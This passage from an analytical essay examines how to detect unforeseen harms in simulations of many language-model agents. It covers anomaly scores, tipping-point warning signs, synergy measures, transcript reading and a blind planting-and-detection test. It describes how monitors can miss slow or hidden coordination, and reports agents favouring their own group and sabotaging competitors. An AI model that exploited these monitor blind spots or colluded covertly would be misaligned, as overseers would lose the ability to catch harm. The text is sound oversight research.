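The published figures look more like simple addition than the compounding Lee warns about, in which small preferences build into structural inequality. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so each pair met about 500/190 ≈ 2.6 times. For Qwen3, an average action raised trust by 0.054 more within a group than between groups. Over 2.6 meetings, that adds up to about 0.14, more than the measured gap of 0.100. The same calculation also gives more than the measured gap for the other five models, so the data show no sign of compounding.

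Lee also expects longer runs to produce larger gaps, since the gap was still growing at the end. But trust cannot exceed 1, and agents almost never criticized or gossiped in another version of the simulation for which Lee publishes detailed action counts. If agents stay that friendly, everyone's trust in everyone else should eventually approach 1, and the gap would close. The gap could persist if trust faded over time or agents chose their own partners.

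In the other version, agents could cooperate or offer alliances in only two of every ten of their own turns. The average trust gap was lower for all six models, although theories of human conflict suggest that scarcity makes groups more hostile. The software replaced friendly actions over the limit with neutral replies, which left agents fewer ways to favour anyone.

### Looking for anything unusual

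*Anomaly detection* does not require a guess about the specific harm. The researcher computes many features of each run, such as message lengths, earnings and response times, and learns their typical values from normal runs. Any run far from these values raises a flag. A simple score adds up the squared deviations:

*D* = Σ [(*x*ᵢ − meanᵢ) / sdᵢ]²

Here *x*ᵢ is the value of feature *i* in the new run, and sdᵢ is the standard deviation of that feature across normal runs. The researcher can instead use only the feature with the largest deviation.

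Adding features covers more kinds of harm but makes each kind harder to detect. The table assumes independent features that follow bell curves, with thresholds that flag 5% of normal runs.

| Effect of the harm | Caught by the sum | Caught by the largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts one of 20 features by 4 standard deviations | 65% | 84% |
| Shifts one of 200 features by 4 standard deviations | 20% | 65% |
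| Shifts all of 20 features by 1 standard deviation | 78% | 35% |

A researcher who guessed the right feature and watched only that one would catch the first two harms 98% of the time. The sum works better for a harm that changes every feature slightly, and the largest deviation works better for one that changes a single feature a lot. Choosing between them therefore still requires a guess about the harm, though a much vaguer one than guessing the exact feature.

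The list of features is also a guess. If all 200 features counted actions by type, none would directly measure the favouritism in Lee's simulation, because they wouldn't record who received each action.

### Early signs of a shift

In 2009, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described warning signs that might precede sudden changes in systems as different as lakes and financial markets. As a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow and each value becomes more similar to the one before.

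A simple model shows why. Suppose that in each round a fraction *k* of the previous deviation from balance remains, and a new random shock with variance *s*² arrives. As long as *k* is below 1, the variance of the deviations settles at

variance = *s*² / (1 − *k*²)

If *k* is 0.5, a disturbance halves in one round, and the variance is 1.3 times *s*². If *k* is 0.9, halving takes about seven rounds, and the variance is 5.3 times *s*². If *k* is 1, the system no longer returns to balance.

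Okawa's model of biased consensus behaves like this near an even split, with *k* equal to λρ*N*/*T*. Slowly lowering the temperature or letting each agent see more of the others would bring *k* closer to 1, and the average choice should start to swing more widely before the group locks into one option. A monitor could detect these swings without knowing what the options mean.

In 2012, the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings found that common warning signs can have high error rates even under favourable assumptions, both missing real transitions and raising false alarms. They also showed that looking only at systems known to have changed is misleading, because some systems tip purely by chance after a run of shocks in the same direction. Such a run makes the fluctuations look larger and slower even though the system was not becoming less stable.

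Replicated experiments avoid this second problem, and simulations are easy to replicate. A researcher could measure the warning signs at the same round in 100 runs, then check whether they were stronger in the runs that later shifted.

But many simulated populations never approach a tipping point gradually. In the numerical example of Okawa's model at a temperature of 0.5, *k* is 2 from the start, and the group is almost unanimous within four rounds. GPT-5's pool under a king collapsed about as quickly. Both changes were too fast to detect a trend in the variance. Variance can also rise just because the shocks become larger, for example when agents start to receive more varied news, so the speed of recovery is worth checking too.

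### Patterns that no single agent shows

Coordination can be invisible in any one agent's record. Suppose agents P and Q each post a 0 or a 1 in every round, and each sequence looks like coin flips. Agent R buys only when the two numbers differ. Neither P's number nor Q's alone helps predict what R does, but together they predict it perfectly.

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

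*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

In the example, the mutual information is zero between P and R and between Q and R, but one bit between R and the pair (P, Q). An ordinary table of correlations between pairs of agents would not show this dependence. Information available only from several sources together is called *synergy*, and information that each source provides separately is called *redundancy*.

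Such measures detected signs of coordination in Riedl's number-guessing groups, whose members exchanged no messages. The measures could therefore reveal coordination through a channel the researcher does not know about, as long as the log includes the agents' actions.

Measures of synergy and redundancy do not show whether coordination is harmful. Agent R might be a cartel member responding to a secret signal, or an arbitrator who steps in whenever two auditors disagree, and the synergy would be one bit either way. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that, in Riedl's results, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. Telling agents to think about what the others might do helped produce this combination. A monitor that flagged high synergy and redundancy would therefore have flagged some of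 the best teams.

The measures also need a lot of data. Ten agents with two options each have 1,024 possible combinations of choices, and a run of 50 rounds can include at most 50 of them. Researchers can examine pairs or small groups instead, but they may miss coordination that involves more agents.

### Reading what the agents wrote

Someone reading a transcript can notice things that nobody defined in advance. In Huang and colleagues' queueing experiment, the first agent moved the third agent forward in four of six trials. In some logs the first agent said it was making an ally, and in others it said it was creating instability for its competitors without disadvantaging itself. A count of completed jobs would not distinguish cooperation from sabotage.

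Reading could also have exposed the favouritism in Lee's simulation. In a repeat of the experiment, agents gave a one-sentence reason for each action. When labels were visible, between 7% and 31% of these reasons mentioned the groups, depending on the model. Even at 7%, someone reading 20 random reasons would have had about a 76% chance of seeing at least one mention. Rare events are much harder to find this way. If one message in 10,000 shows a problem, a random sample of 100 messages has only about a 1% chance of including one that does.

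Lee treats the stated reasons as evidence that the agents deliberately considered group identity. But most of the reasons did not mention the groups, and because the required format placed the reason after the action, some may be after-the-fact justifications. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents' statements about who was responsible for a decision had little connection with how much they had compromised. It therefore recommends examining agents' behaviour trial by trial instead of relying on their reports.

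In that study, agents moved towards their partners' choices about as much as people did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment found in pairs of people. A researcher who measured only the outcome, in this case the amount of convergence, would have missed the difference.

Long transcripts require automated readers, which can make mistakes. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts from the July incident and relied heavily on AI agents it described as "often-unreliable" to analyse them. Researchers must also decide what to tell an automated reader to look for. Asking it to find discrimination has the same problem as choosing a statistic, because it can miss harms the researchers didn't think of, while asking it to find anything concerning leaves it to decide what is concerning. It may also overlook the same problems as the agents it checks, especially if they run the same model.

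### Why unusual and harmful are different

An unusual run may be harmless or even better than normal. When labels became visible in Lee's simulation, Qwen3 agents shifted about ten percentage points of their actions from compliments to cooperation. An anomaly detector would probably have flagged this change, but the counts alone could mean that the agents had simply become more cooperative. The favouritism was visible only when the actions were broken down by recipient.

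An anomaly detector can miss a harm that occurs in every run, because the harm is not unusual. In Flint and colleagues' naming game, large populations almost always settled on the same word. A detector trained on these runs would classify that collective bias as normal and flag the few populations that settled on the other word.

Slow harms can escape detection in a similar way if the baseline moves with them. Suppose a price starts at 10 and rises by 1% each round, and a monitor flags any price more than 10% above the average of the previous ten rounds. The price is never more than about 6% above that average, so the monitor never flags it, even though the price doubles in 70 rounds. A monitor using Huang and colleagues' fixed threshold of 15 would flag it in round 41.

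The fixed threshold works because it comes from outside the run, in this case from the cost of the product. Other outside standards include a minimum income for every agent, a sustainable harvest level, and the outcome when a simple rule replaces the agents. All of them depend on someone's judgment of what would count as harm, whereas comparing runs with one another can show only which ones differ.

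### A fair test

Testing whether a set of measures can catch unanticipated harms requires two teams. One plants harms in a simulation, and the other chooses the statistics without knowing what those harms are. The test could work as follows:

1. The measuring team learns the purpose and rules of the simulation and receives some clean runs. It fixes its statistics, thresholds and reading procedure in writing.
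2. The planting team creates runs with several kinds of harm, along with clean runs and runs that are odd but harmless, such as one in which an expert quickly persuades everyone of the right answer.
3. A third party checks that the planted harms really occurred, removes any clues from the files and shuffles the runs.
4. The measuring team says which runs it would flag, who it thinks is harmed and how.
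5. The third party scores the detected harms, the false alarms and the explanations.

The team planting the harms should use incentives and rules as well as secret instructions to individual agents. If one agent is secretly told to sabotage the group, testing that agent alone might reveal the harm. A payment rule that rewards each agent for passing problems on to the next would be a better test of whether the statistics can detect emergent harm.

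Without the odd but harmless runs, a detector that flags everything unusual would get a perfect score. The explanations help show whether a detector found the harm itself or something that happened to accompany it, such as longer messages. For comparison, another group could spend the same number of hours reading a random sample of transcripts. The statistics would have added little if these readers did just as well.

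If one team planted harms in a simulation and another tried to detect them, the precision of the results would depend more on the number of kinds of harm than on the number of runs. If the measuring team caught seven of ten kinds, the 95% interval for the share of all possible harms it would catch would run from about 35% to 93%, even if the ten were a random sample. In practice, the ten would reflect what the planting team could imagine. If both teams had read the same papers, many of the planted harms would not be truly unanticipated, so it would help to recruit planters from other fields, such as labour law or market regulation. Each kind of harm can be used only once, because the measuring team knows about it afterwards.

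Nobody appears to have published this kind of test on a population of language-model agents. In the closest experiments, the researchers planted the problems themselves. Wu and colleagues hid their instructions from the other agents but knew which bias to measure, Pitre and colleagues created the dominant speaker that their influence measure was supposed to detect, and Rahman and colleagues knew where they had tampered with the financial assistant. We therefore do not know how often any of these statistics would catch a harm that its users had not foreseen.
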